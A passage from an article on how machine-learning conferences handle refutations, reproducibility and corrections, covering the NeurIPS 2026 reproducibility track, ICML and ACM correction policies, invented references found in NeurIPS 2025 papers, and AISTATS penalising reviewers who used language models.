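Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a method for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion with the original authors. That should catch many mistakes, but it would also give the authors a chance to delay.

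Finding reviewers for a refutations track is the harder problem. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that conferences have too few qualified reviewers, and the track would draw on the same people. Checking a flaw that somebody has already described takes less work than finding it, but judging a disputed experiment can still mean running it again.

### What conferences have changed

NeurIPS has come closest to adopting the proposal. In May 2026 it announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018 as an exercise in repeating published results, would become an official track that year. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, this is the first time the challenge has had a dedicated place at a major machine-learning conference. The organisers say a careful attempt that fails to reproduce a result is as valuable as one that confirms it. Authors present their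 challenge papers in Sydney alongside main-track papers.

The new track is narrower than a refutations track and fairly slow. A study must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the deadline for doing so was 30 September for the 2026 track. The organisers invite studies that test the limits of a claim, so a paper like ARC Prize's analysis might fit. But their announcement doesn't mention linking studies to the papers they examine or letting the original authors reply formally. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment.

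Formal correction of accepted papers has changed less. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who discover a significant error before final publication to tell the programme chairs and then correct or retract the paper. The rule doesn't cover errors found later, when most outside critics begin examining the work. By contrast, ACM, a large publisher of computing research, has a written policy on withdrawing, correcting, retracting and removing published work.

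An independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS's 2025 meeting. The NeurIPS board replied that such references didn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content and that working out the implications would take much more effort. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman argued that conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result. She cared less about whether NeurIPS corrected or retracted the 2025 papers than about whether it made clear that it wouldn't tolerate invented references in future.

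Conferences do punish people who break rules before the meeting. A commenter on Hullman's post quoted an email from the organisers of AISTATS, a smaller machine-learning conference, who had caught some reviewers using language models against its policy. They lowered the decisions on those reviewers' own submissions by one level, and 15 papers went from acceptance to rejection. It is much easier to prove that a reviewer broke such a rule than that a paper's main result is wrong.
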